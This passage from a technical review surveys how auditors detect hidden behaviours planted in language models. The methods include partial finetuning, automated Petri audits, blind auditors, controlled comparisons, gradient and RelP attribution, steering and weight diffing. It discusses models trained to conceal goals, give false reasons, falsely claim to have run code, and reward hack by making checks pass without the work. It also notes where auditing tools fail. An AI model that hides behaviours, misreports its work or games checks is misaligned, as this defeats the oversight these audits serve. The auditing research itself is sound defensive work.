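Training on examples of a behaviour can produce that behaviour even in a clean model, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the suspect model had already learned it. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the suspect model with a control model, or the suspected behaviour with other behaviours.

With 5% of the parameters trained, the test model showed more of the hidden behaviour than its control in all five pairs. With too few parameters trained, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the difference between them disappeared. For most behaviours the difference was largest with 3–10% trained.

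However, the test models had already been finetuned on about twice as many examples as the controls, which might have made them learn faster. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers trained each of the five test models on all five behaviours, and at 5% four of them came close to their fully trained level only on their own hidden behaviour. The exception was the model that leaves lists unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned well.

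The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven models from AuditBench using examples that were only related to it. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks inside AI companies. The method separated all seven from the model they came from, most clearly at 10–20% of the parameters. But the researchers had chosen these seven from 13 because they clearly showed their behaviour when triggered, so the result is only weak evidence about fainter behaviours.

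They also tested the method on behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't. Roughly a million attempts to make it lash out at the user had failed, as had about 920,000 attempts to make it recommend hard drugs.

| Behaviour in the training examples | R at 5% of parameters | When it first appeared |
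|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | 0.64 | By 5% |
| Lashing out at the user | 0.00 | At 10%, with R = 0.24 |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | At 15%, with R = 0.11 |

This agrees with the search, which is encouraging because the search was independent. But a false claim to have run code is closer to how an assistant normally writes than an angry outburst, so perhaps any model would learn it faster. Running the same three behaviours on a control model would test this.

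The researchers used control models for Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of a conversation. Training 15–25% of the parameters was enough to bring out distress in full in Gemma, but not in two comparable models. When they compared behaviours within Gemma, R at 5% was 0.89 for distress and zero for answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds. The 0.89 slightly overstates the effect of training, because Gemma scored 15 for distress before any training and 39 after full training, so R would have been 0.38 with no training at all. Subtracting the starting score from both the 5% score and the full-training score gives 0.83, which supports the same conclusion.

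Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The auditor needs examples of the suspected behaviour and permission to finetune the model. A positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour, so an auditor could learn that a model favours used cars in some context without learning which context.

### What an automated auditor has read

When a language model does the auditing, the prompt it is given can affect the findings. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out with the target model. Three judge models then scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. One behaviour they scored was reward hacking, which here means that a coding agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work.

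Some auditors received only a description of the behaviour and the setting. Others also received a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark together with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. These are the average reward-hacking scores, from about 20 audits each:

| Auditor and target | Description only | With codebase | With transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
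| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on which model audited it and what that auditor had read.

The transcripts seem to have mattered less than the abstract. Slater and colleagues got most of the increase when they supplied only the abstract. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so it may have shown the auditor how to build a scenario that invites cheating. With a description of reward hacking from another study, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a collection of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. Neither the transcripts nor the codebases consistently affected the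 other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

Grok 4.5 may really cheat when a task is impossible, so a higher score isn't necessarily an artefact. But the experiment included no models whose tendency to cheat was already known, so it can't show which score best reflects the target's normal behaviour. Anyone comparing a suspect model with a control should at least give the auditor model the same material for both. If the auditor model read about the suspected behaviour only when auditing the suspect, that could produce a difference as large as the one between 1.7 and 6.1.

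### Auditors that don't know the answer

A blind auditor has to work out a model's hidden behaviour without being told what to look for. Prasanna and colleagues used one to check whether distillation makes hidden behaviours easier to find. For each of 14 AuditBench models trained to conceal a behaviour, they trained the original Llama model to imitate its replies to ordinary chat questions. They hoped the resulting student would pick up the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it.

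When the prompt told the models to state their special goal, the students described the hidden behaviour in 65% of replies on average, compared with 22% for the original models they had imitated. The students' figure comes from the best of 35 checkpoints, which favours them. Taking the best of 35 simulated evaluations for the original models would have raised their rate only to about 26%, so selecting the best checkpoint explains little of the difference.

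In those tests the judge knew the hidden behaviour. In the blind version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a few randomly chosen answers and described the behaviour without a list of options. A separate judge then compared the description with the true behaviour. Given three answers, the auditor identified at least the topic 78% of the time for students and 38% of the time for the original models. The test wasn't completely blind, because the researchers had used the true behaviour to choose each student's checkpoint.

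Keeping the auditor blind doesn't remove artefacts that are already in the answers. Prasanna and colleagues also gave the auditor 50 answers from the ordinary Llama model, which had no planted behaviour:

| What Llama's system prompt said | Share of audits that correctly found nothing |
|---|---|
| Only a name and a developer | 53% |
| It has a secret goal and should be open about it | 49% |
| It has a special goal and must never deny it | 8% |

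The auditor raised a false alarm about half the time even when the system prompt didn't mention a goal. This may be partly because its instructions were to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence was weak.

The instructions also told the auditor to look for consistency. A model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same specific behaviour repeatedly, while a model without one tends to invent generic goals that change between answers. This is a sensible test, but Llama repeatedly invented goals about user engagement, which the auditor often mistook for a planted behaviour. A model can repeat a claim because of the base model's habits or, as with the false reasons in Pando, because it was trained to misdescribe itself.

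Blind auditors were also better at finding the topic than the condition. For one student, the auditor typically reported that the model advocates animal welfare, but missed that it withholds information from users who might harm animals. With 50 answers and the most direct prompt, the auditor identified the full behaviour in 49% of audits of the students and 62% of audits of the original models. An auditor looking for a rule needs the condition, so a confession that gives only the topic is a starting point for further tests.

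### Running a controlled comparison

Before looking at any replies, the auditor should choose the prompts, the number of runs and what will count as showing the behaviour. Auditors who change prompts as they go tend to keep the ones that happened to work on the suspect model. They can still explore freely beforehand if they leave those replies out of the final count. If a language model writes the prompts, the auditor should set its instructions and reading material in advance, instead of the prompts themselves.

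The next step is to run every test on both the suspect model and a control model, with the same settings. The best control was finetuned similarly on the same kinds of input, but without the rule. The base model is often easier to get, but it also differs from the suspect in whatever else the finetuning changed, such as the format of its answers.

Using both kinds of control can help find the source of an artefact. Prasanna and colleagues also distilled a student from a model with no planted behaviour. At the student's worst checkpoint, the judge counted 16.5% of its replies as admitting to a wish for emotional attachment, compared with 9% before distillation. The prompt alone could therefore produce many of the false admissions. The rest might come from the distillation, or from picking the worst of 35 checkpoints.

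The auditor should then shuffle the replies from both models and remove anything that identifies their source before the judge sees them. The auditor may need to describe the behaviour to the judge, but shouldn't reveal which model is the suspect. The judge also shouldn't count words that the auditor wrote in a prefill as evidence of the behaviour. Using several judges shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. The three judges in Slater and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on how strongly a target had shown a behaviour.

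### Comparing the rates

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that somebody planted the suspected behaviour, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the behaviour then appears in a run, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (rate in the suspect ÷ rate in the control)

This uses the suspect's rate as an estimate for models with the planted behaviour, and the control's rate as an estimate for models without it. The following figures are invented:

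| Rate in the suspect | Rate in the control | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 1.14 | 11% |
| 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

The suspect model shows the behaviour in 40% of runs in both rows. An auditor without a control would therefore report the same result for each, although it is strong evidence in one row and almost none in the other.

More runs help little when the two rates are close. If the rates in the first row were exactly right and the runs were independent, seeing the behaviour in 40 out of 100 suspect runs would raise the probability only to about 16%. With the rates in the second row, the same result would make the auditor practically certain.

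In practice the auditor has to estimate both rates. With 100 runs per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about −8 to 18 percentage points in the first row and 28 to 48 in the second. The first interval includes zero, so the models may not differ. The auditor would need about 720 runs of each model to distinguish 40% from 35%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. A hundred replies to one prompt are therefore less informative than one reply to each of a hundred prompts.

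Even a clear difference between the two models shows only that they respond differently to these prompts. A five-point gap could come from an unrelated difference in their finetuning. Comparing several control models with each other would show how large such gaps usually are.

Finally, the auditor should turn the finding into a rule and test it on new inputs, without prefills, personas or leading questions. For one of the models made by Kane and colleagues, the rule might be "leave out the warning if nobody reviews the reply". The auditor would write new requests that involve a danger and send each one with and without a statement that nobody reviews the reply. If the rule is right, the model should leave out the warnings only when the statement is included, and the control should give them in both cases.

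### Auditing without a control model

An auditor who has only the suspect model can use other hypotheses as controls. The auditor asks the model "Why do you prefer used cars?", and also asks why it prefers new cars, or cars with a manual gearbox. If it accepts every suggestion, its agreement about used cars is not evidence that it learned to prefer them. This test needs only black-box access, and uses the same logic as the Greek and bird examples that Kane and colleagues used with Gemma. The alternatives should be about equally plausible, because a model may find it easier to justify buying used cars than buying white ones.

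Public models can also stand in for the missing control. If several of them respond to a prefill in the same way as the suspect model, the prefill is probably responsible. If they respond differently, the difference is weaker evidence than a difference from a matched control would be, because unrelated models differ in many other ways.

The auditor can also ask open questions that don't mention the hypothesis, and give the answers to a blind auditor. Specific claims that recur, such as a preference for used cars, deserve more attention than generic ones about user engagement.

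The most direct approach is to ignore the model's descriptions of itself and test its decisions with minimal pairs. Without a control model, minimal pairs can show that the model follows the rule, but not that finetuning introduced it.

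## Reading the rule from activations and gradients

An auditor who has the weights can measure how strongly the word "used" affects the model's preference for "yes" on each car, without asking the model more questions or relying on what it writes about itself. It is hard to find a measurement that reflects the decision, because the model's activations also contain much information about the car that its rule doesn't use.

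### Scoring each field with gradients

The simplest measurement starts from Δ, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Zhong and colleagues ran each model on a car description and differentiated Δ with respect to the embedding of every input token. An embedding in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so each token gets 2,304 slopes. They reduced these to one score per token and added up the scores of the tokens in each field:

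score of token t = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖ = √(sum of the squared slopes)

score of a field = sum of the scores of its tokens

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t. Squaring the slopes keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. For example, slopes of 3 and −4 add up to −1, but the vector they form has length 5. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) found that a similar measure, the sum of the absolute slopes, worked better than a plain sum. It also warned that gradient scores can be unreliable for some datasets and types of model.

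Squaring the slopes also removes the direction of the effect. A high score for condition shows that Δ is sensitive to condition, but not whether "used" leads to "yes" or "no", so the auditor has to learn the direction from the answers.

The auditor model, GPT-5.1, received the scores for each of the ten sampled cars and the average for each field, along with a note that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule.

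### How RelP changes the calculation

Relevance patching, or RelP, was the most successful tool in Pando. Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It runs the model forwards as usual, but changes how the calculation passes backwards through four kinds of component:

| Component | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a state by its overall size | Includes the input's effect on the divisor | Treats the divisor as fixed |
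| Activation function g(z) | Uses the slope, g′(z) | Uses the ratio g(z)/z |
| Product of two computed numbers | Gives each factor full credit | Gives each factor half the credit |
| Attention | Follows both the attention weights and the information passed on | Treats the attention weights as fixed |

Gemma's activation function, GELU, shows why this can help. For an input of about −0.75, it outputs −0.17 and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives no credit to anything that affected the output through this unit. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is about 0.23, so credit still passes back through the unit.

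The result is now closer to an estimate of how much each token contributed to Δ, and no longer describes the effect of a tiny change to the input. RelP treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can also miss a field that matters only because it changes where the model attends. Pando's finetuning altered the matrices that help set those weights, so the models could have learned to use fields in this way. RelP still did better than the ordinary gradient, which suggests that most of the relevant information was not carried by changes in attention.

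### Scores for a model that recommends used cars

Zhong and colleagues show the output of several tools for a model whose rule is "yes if used". The model answers "yes" to a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. The field scores appear under the heading for RelP, and their size is consistent with that method, since condition averages 9.0 with RelP and 34.5 with the ordinary gradient when it is in the rule. The table compares each score with the field's average in car-buying models whose rules don't use that field.

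| Field | RelP score for this car | Average when not in the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Price | 6.82 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Year | 4.80 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Horsepower | 3.74 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Interior | 3.08 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Miles per gallon | 2.09 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Seats | 1.99 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Drivetrain | 1.78 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Brand | 1.62 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

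Condition scores highest, but only 15% above price, so an auditor who saw only the first column might reasonably suspect that the rule uses both. The ratios make it much clearer that the rule uses condition, not price, because price scores about 7 even when the model ignores it, while condition usually scores far less than it did here.

This is probably partly because Gemma splits numbers into single digits. A five-digit price therefore adds at least five token scores to its field, while "used" adds one. GPT-5.1 didn't receive the averages for irrelevant fields, and an auditor of a deployed model wouldn't have them either. But an auditor with the base model could estimate them by finetuning a few copies on other rules.

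A single car can also give a misleading ranking. In the model whose rule tests only miles per gallon, that field had by far the highest score on the printed cars that got a "no", at between 29.6 and 43.1. On one car that got a "yes", it scored 2.5 and price scored 6.5. On another, it wasn't among the top four. Perhaps the model outputs "yes" by default and has learned to output "no" when the mileage figure is high, so small changes below the threshold hardly affect Δ. Averaged over all ten cars, miles per gallon ranked first, with 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower. An auditor should therefore compute gradients on several inputs that get a "yes" and several that get a "no".

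### Logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

The other white-box tools in Pando display what the model's internal states contain. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into logits:

logits at layer ℓ = U · norm(h at layer ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream at the last token and U is the matrix that converts states into scores for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-5.1 received the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the model's 26 layers. For the used BMW, "yes" is the highest-scoring token by layer 12. This shows roughly when the answer emerges, but the auditor already knows the answer and needs the reason for it.

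A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and most of the strengths f are zero for any given input. Another language model labels each feature from texts that activate it. Pando used GemmaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, and selected the features whose gradients suggested the most influence on Δ. For the used BMW, the selected labels include some that are of little use for auditing a car-buying model, such as "code structure and related programming concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

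Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping only features whose labels matched keywords about cars, which reduced the list from about 520 to 137. The filtered list included a feature for "phrases indicating the condition and quality of items", but also features for the BMW brand and vehicle safety. The mention of condition isn't evidence about the rule, because in a version without the keyword filter, the labels mentioned condition about 123 times per car when the rule used it and 110 times when it didn't.

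Circuit tracing tries to show how the features affect each other. It uses transcoders, networks trained to imitate parts of the model's layers with sparse features, and draws a graph from the input tokens through these features to the output. Each connection has a weight that shows whether one feature promotes or suppresses another. The graphs were too large for GPT-5.1, so the researchers kept the features that seemed relevant to the fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens. This may have removed something useful, and the remaining text was still very long for a rule that might fit in five words.

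### Results in Pando

These are the results for the 240 models trained to answer without reasons:

| What GPT-5.1 received besides the ten answers | Held-out accuracy (%) | Field F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Tokens most similar to the internal state | 74.6 | 62.4 |
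| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 61.6 |

Only the two gradient-based tools improved on the answers alone. RelP's advantage of 4.7 percentage points is larger than the margins of error, whereas the ordinary gradient's 2.9 points is less certain. The other tools made no clear difference to accuracy or to F1. (Whether RelP did better than the best possible inference from the answers is a separate question.)

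RelP also remained accurate when the models had learned to give false reasons, at 78.7% against 75.0% for the answers alone. GPT-5.1 showed no significant tendency to name the fields in the false reasons. With only three answers per model, RelP's lead grew to about ten percentage points.

Gradient-based tools had a smaller lead over the answers alone in some of the robustness checks. Zhong and colleagues trained more car-buying models, using one fixed sentence format for training and testing instead of about a thousand templates. RelP then scored 76.4%, the gradient 74.7% and the answers alone 74.2%. With a format that listed the fields one per line, the gradient scored 77.9%, ahead of RelP at 76.8% and the answers alone at 71.6%.

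### Why knowing the fields may not help much

RelP improved the auditor's choice of fields far more than its predictions, especially for the deeper rules:

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP's accuracy (%) | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Gain over answers alone (points) | 2.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| RelP's field F1 (%) | 98.6 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| Gain over answers alone (points) | 6.1 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

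Knowing the fields can add little at depth 1 because ten answers are usually enough to find the rule. At depth 4, the answers alone are nearly useless, so knowing the fields might help a lot.

A list of fields doesn't give the auditor the thresholds. A depth-4 tree contains 15 tests, and each numeric test can have its own threshold. Eight of the tests are on the bottom level, where each applies to an eighth of the cars, so ten random answers include, on average, little more than one relevant car for each of those tests. The auditor may know that price matters but be unable to tell whether the threshold is $40,000 or $60,000.

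The auditor also has to guess the answer for any combination of test results it hasn't seen. After ten random answers, many more combinations remain unseen at depth 4 than at depth 2, so knowing the fields helps much more with the simpler rule.

RelP didn't find all the fields at depth 4 either. The rules that GPT-5.1 wrote with its help named fewer than two of the four on average, though 81% of the fields they named were correct. An auditor who knows two of the four fields and their thresholds can divide the cars into four groups, but the answer within each group still depends on the missing fields. If half of the 16 combinations, chosen at random, lead to "yes", then predicting the more common answer in each group would be right about 66% of the time, even with unlimited answers to learn from. RelP's 60.8% is not far below that.

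GPT-5.1 sometimes left out a field that RelP had found. For example, it omitted horsepower from the rule about colour, horsepower and drivetrain, even though those three fields had the highest average scores. A different auditor might have made better use of the scores.

### What the tools' scores depend on

Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' output directly to check whether GPT-5.1 was at fault. They gave each of the five two-valued car fields a score for every sampled car. For the gradient-based tools, they used the field score described above. For the logit lens, they used the average logit of the field's name. For the sparse autoencoders, they based the score on the activation strength of features whose labels mentioned the field.

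They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from the field's identity alone. Next they added the field's value, such as "used" or "new", and finally whether the field was in the model's rule. A result of 1 would mean these facts explain all the variation.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether it is in the rule |
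|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Active but generally rare autoencoder features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

RelP's scores depended mainly on whether the model used the field. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was, so they would look much the same for a model that uses colour and a model that ignores it. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of two of the autoencoder versions. The scores from the version that selected features by gradient reflected neither, perhaps because its features rarely had labels related to cars.

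This example shows the difference between information a model represents and information it uses. Every car-buying model has to process the word "used" in the description, so a tool that detects the word will detect it in all of them.

Using only two-valued fields made the gradient-based tools look somewhat better than they would on the full list. Price has a high score even when the model ignores it, so including the numeric fields would presumably increase the share explained by which field it is. A second test avoided this problem by comparing, for each of the ten fields, models that use the field with models that don't. Averaged over the fields, RelP gave the higher score to the model that uses the field in about 90% of comparisons, and the ordinary gradient did so in about 85%. The logit lens and the autoencoders were at chance, around 50%.

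These tests are less conclusive about what the autoencoders had captured. A feature that carried the decision would add nothing to the score for condition if its label was vague or missing. The uninformative labelled output therefore doesn't establish that the features were uninformative. Neither test included circuit tracing.

### An automated search for a better auditor

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the auditor. It produced 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600. It started with an auditor that combined ordinary gradients with prefilled explanations and switched to RelP within five minutes.

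One of the better ideas was to use the RelP scores to choose fields and the model's answers to choose a threshold for each. The program took the highest-scoring fields, tried every possible threshold on the ten sampled cars, and gave GPT-5.1 the best rule for each field. For the miles-per-gallon model, "32 or less" matched all ten answers, while the best rule about the car's year matched eight.

| Models | RelP accuracy (%) | Final auditor's accuracy (%) |
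|---|---|---|
| Car buyers | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Films and policy violations | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Models trained on false reasons | 78.7 | 79.5 |

Most of these gains are within the margins of error. The agent discarded more than 45 other ideas, including autoencoder features, attention weights, hidden states and probes. When the researchers encouraged it to look for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", it spent four and a half hours on such methods, all of which made the auditor worse. The agent found better ways to present and combine gradients, answers and explanations, but no new source of information about the rule.

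This is only mild evidence that no better source exists. A single coding agent did the searching. It had to use the same fixed inputs throughout, and its interpretability tools had not been adapted to the finetuned models.

The final auditor can put its own mistaken guess into the model's explanation, a flaw that would matter in a real audit. If one field's score is at least one and a half times the next highest, the auditor writes that field into the prefill, for example "yes, because the price". In the miles-per-gallon model, price led by more than that margin on a car that got a "yes". The transcript then gives the model's explanation as "yes, because the price is $61,135". Going by the auditor's own rule, the auditor had supplied the words "the price". A reader could mistake this explanation for independent confirmation of the score, when it only repeats the same error.

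### Rules made from internal variables

Readouts of internal states may still be useful for finding rules, despite Pando's failures. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such readouts to predict the decisions of text classifiers finetuned for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm. The main experiments used small Qwen models with 0.8 billion parameters.

J-Miner uses a variant of the logit lens. Before converting an intermediate state into words, it multiplies the state by an average Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer:

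word scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(Jℓ · h at layer ℓ)

J-Miner collects the highest-scoring words across layers and text positions, excluding class names. Each word becomes a binary variable that is on for a text if the word appears anywhere in that text's collected readouts. J-Miner picks the variables whose frequency differs most between the texts the classifier puts in one class and those it puts in the other. It then fits a simple weighted rule to the classifier's decisions and tests the rule on new texts.

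| Number of variables | Agreement with the classifier, six yes/no tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 88.8 |

Always predicting the classifier's more common answer would match the classifier 50% to 57% of the time, depending on the task. Rules based on words in the text also did much worse. On the five tasks where Gao and colleagues could compare them fully, one internal variable gave 80.4% agreement, while 32 words gave 74.6%.

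J-Miner probably succeeded where Pando's logit lens failed because it selected variables by comparing them with the classifier's decisions on a whole set of texts, whereas GPT-5.1 had ten answers and a general list of tokens. When Gao and colleagues applied the same selection procedure to the ordinary logit lens and to autoencoder features, small rules still recovered much of the classifiers' behaviour. This suggests that the selection matters at least as much as the choice of readout.

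The variable names in such a rule can mislead an auditor. In one example, the variables "worse" and "amazing" are both on for a text that contains neither word. The names are labels for internal states, so a rule containing "amazing" doesn't mean that the classifier looks for the word or even for praise. The auditor still has to find out which inputs produce those states.

The rules may also describe the task more than the classifier. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, average agreement with the classifier hardly changed, at 88.7%. The best evidence that the rules capture something specific to the classifier would be that they predict its mistakes. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original rules matched the classifier's answer 66.2% of the time, and the refitted ones 63.7%. Both sets of rules used variables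 selected using the classifier's decisions, so they weren't completely independent. Even so, a general account of what makes a comment toxic would explain most of the agreement.

The paper also includes a more direct causal test. Deletions guided by the rule moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction more often than comparable random deletions did. Agreement alone couldn't have shown causation, because an internal variable can correlate with a decision without influencing it.

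### Testing a tool that answers in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. If an auditor asked the oracle which field decided the car buyer's answer, it could read "used" and "yes" from the activations and make a plausible guess without any information about the rule.

To check for this, the auditor can keep the text fixed and change the rule. Suppose one test model answers "yes" if a car is used, and another answers "yes" if it costs under $30,000. Both answer "yes" for a used Toyota at $9,000, so their inputs and outputs are the same. If the oracle names the car's condition as the rule for both, it will be right about one of them without having read the rule. The auditor should repeat this for many cars and pairs of models, and count a case as a success only if the oracle correctly tells the two rules apart.

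The same control works for any readout. Pando's logit lens would fail it too, because its scores for the field names barely depended on which rule the model followed. An oracle that passes might still not work on a deployed model, whose rule is likely to be less tidy than either of these rules.

### What gradients miss

Pando is a favourable test for gradients because each field corresponds to a few identifiable tokens. Zhong and colleagues point this out, and say they trust their negative results more than their positive ones. A rule such as "yes if the advertisement sounds desperate" does not depend on any particular word, so adding up token scores would not help the auditor much.

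Details of the method can also matter a lot. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested four kinds of attribution on older language classifiers that relied on simple word-based shortcuts. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that people had judged too simplistic worked very well on one type of model.

A gradient can be close to zero for an input that completely determines the answer. Suppose that the car's condition affects Δ through an S-shaped function:

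Δ = 10 / (1 + e to the power −z) − 5, with z = 6 for a used car and −6 for a new one

Changing a car's condition from "used" to "new" lowers Δ from 4.98 to −4.98 and reverses the answer. But for a used car, the slope of Δ with respect to z is only 0.025, so an auditor who relied on the gradient might conclude that condition hardly matters. The slope is small because the function is saturated, meaning it has flattened out and small changes in z have little effect.

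The auditor can deal with saturation by taking a large step instead of a small one. Replacing the word "used" with "new" does this without access to the weights. An auditor who has the weights can also use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from one input to the other. In the example, the average slope between −6 and 6 is 0.83, and multiplying it by the distance of 12 gives the full change in Δ of about 9.95.

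Interactions between fields cause a different problem, which replacing one word doesn't solve. Suppose Δ is 5 for "yes" and −5 for "no", and consider how much it changes when the auditor alters only the car's condition:

| Car | "Yes if used and cheap" | "Yes if used or cheap" | "Yes for cheap used cars and expensive new ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used, cheap | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Used, expensive | 0 | 10 | 10 |
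| New, cheap | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| New, expensive | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Condition makes no difference to an expensive car under the first rule or to a cheap one under the second. Testing several kinds of car solves the problem for all three rules. Changing both fields together reverses the answer for a cheap used car under the second rule but never changes the answer under the third.

The third rule shows an advantage of scoring only the size of an effect. Being used raises Δ for cheap cars and lowers it for expensive ones, so a signed average would be zero. Pando's scores have no sign, so averaging them over several cars would still show that a car's condition matters.

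### Changing the internal state

An auditor can also test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model, with activation patching or with steering. Steering adds a chosen direction to the state:

h′ = h + α · v

To build v, the auditor can subtract the average state for new cars from the average for otherwise identical used ones. The number α sets how much of v is added or subtracted. If adding v makes the model more likely to recommend new cars, and subtracting it makes it less likely to recommend used ones, the model probably uses whatever v represents.

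*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* found bias that input-output tests had largely missed. Changing a word in the input tests only one way of expressing an idea, such as a person's gender, while a steering direction can represent the idea itself, even when the text conveys it only through scattered hints. Because steering only tests hypotheses, the auditor has to suspect the right idea first.

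Steering takes a larger step than a gradient does, so saturation is less of a problem. But if α is too big, the internal state may be unlike anything the model normally computes, and the answer may change only because the model is malfunctioning. The auditor should use strengths no larger than the natural difference between the model's internal states for used and new cars, and check that random directions of the same length have less effect.

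The direction v may also represent more than condition. If the used cars in the sample were cheaper than the new ones, v will partly represent price, and the auditor could mistake an effect of price for an effect of condition. Matching the cars on every other listed field prevents this for those fields, but it can't remove associations that the model itself makes. For instance, the word "used" might make the model represent the car as unreliable. To find out whether the word or the association drives the answer, the auditor could steer towards "unreliable" while the text describes the car as new.

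## Comparing the finetuned model with the model it came from

Most of the white-box tools that Zhong and colleagues tried on their car buyers displayed information that any model would have after reading a car advertisement. An auditor who also has the base model can subtract that information. For each weight matrix, the difference is

D = W′ − W

where W is the matrix before finetuning and W′ the matrix after it. If a rule is in the weights, it is somewhere in D, because D contains everything that finetuning changed. If the operator only wrote the rule into the prompt, D is zero. Without the prompt, the two models then give identical logits and activations.

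D also contains changes that nobody intended. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had finetuned on false facts about five unrelated subjects, including cake baking and Roman concrete. For all five, comparison with the base model repeatedly revealed the name of an expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across subjects. She appeared in 25–56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. Finding her name would tell an auditor something about the training data but would not identify the facts the researchers meant to plant.

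### What the auditor needs

Some comparisons need both models' weights or activations, while others need only their next-token probabilities. Token-by-token comparisons also require both models to split text into the same tokens.

When someone finetunes a public model and releases the result, the auditor can usually download the original. A company that trains its own model may never release the earlier checkpoint, so the auditor would have to ask for it. There seems to be no published count of how often outside auditors lack the base model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a write-up of one comparison method, suggests two uses where access is less of a problem. Developers can audit their own finetuned models, and researchers can check adapters that strangers have uploaded for a public model.

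### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a finetuned model's activations reveal the subject of its training even while it reads unrelated text. Their method, the activation difference lens, starts with 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Both models read the first five tokens of each sample, and the auditor records the residual stream at the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, the auditor then averages the difference over all the samples:

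average difference at j = mean of (finetuned state at j − base state at j)

Whatever depends on the particular text should mostly cancel out, which leaves what finetuning adds to every text.

The logit lens can turn this average difference into words, but Patchscope worked better here. It uses a prompt in which each of several words appears twice in a row. The auditor inserts the average difference at the last position, and the model tends to continue with a word that matches it. The auditor can also steer the finetuned model with a multiple of the average difference while it answers ordinary requests. A language model helps find the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

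For a small model finetuned on false facts about baking, Patchscope's top token was "Culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, had to describe what each model had been finetuned to do. It could send a limited number of prompts, each to both the finetuned model and the base model.

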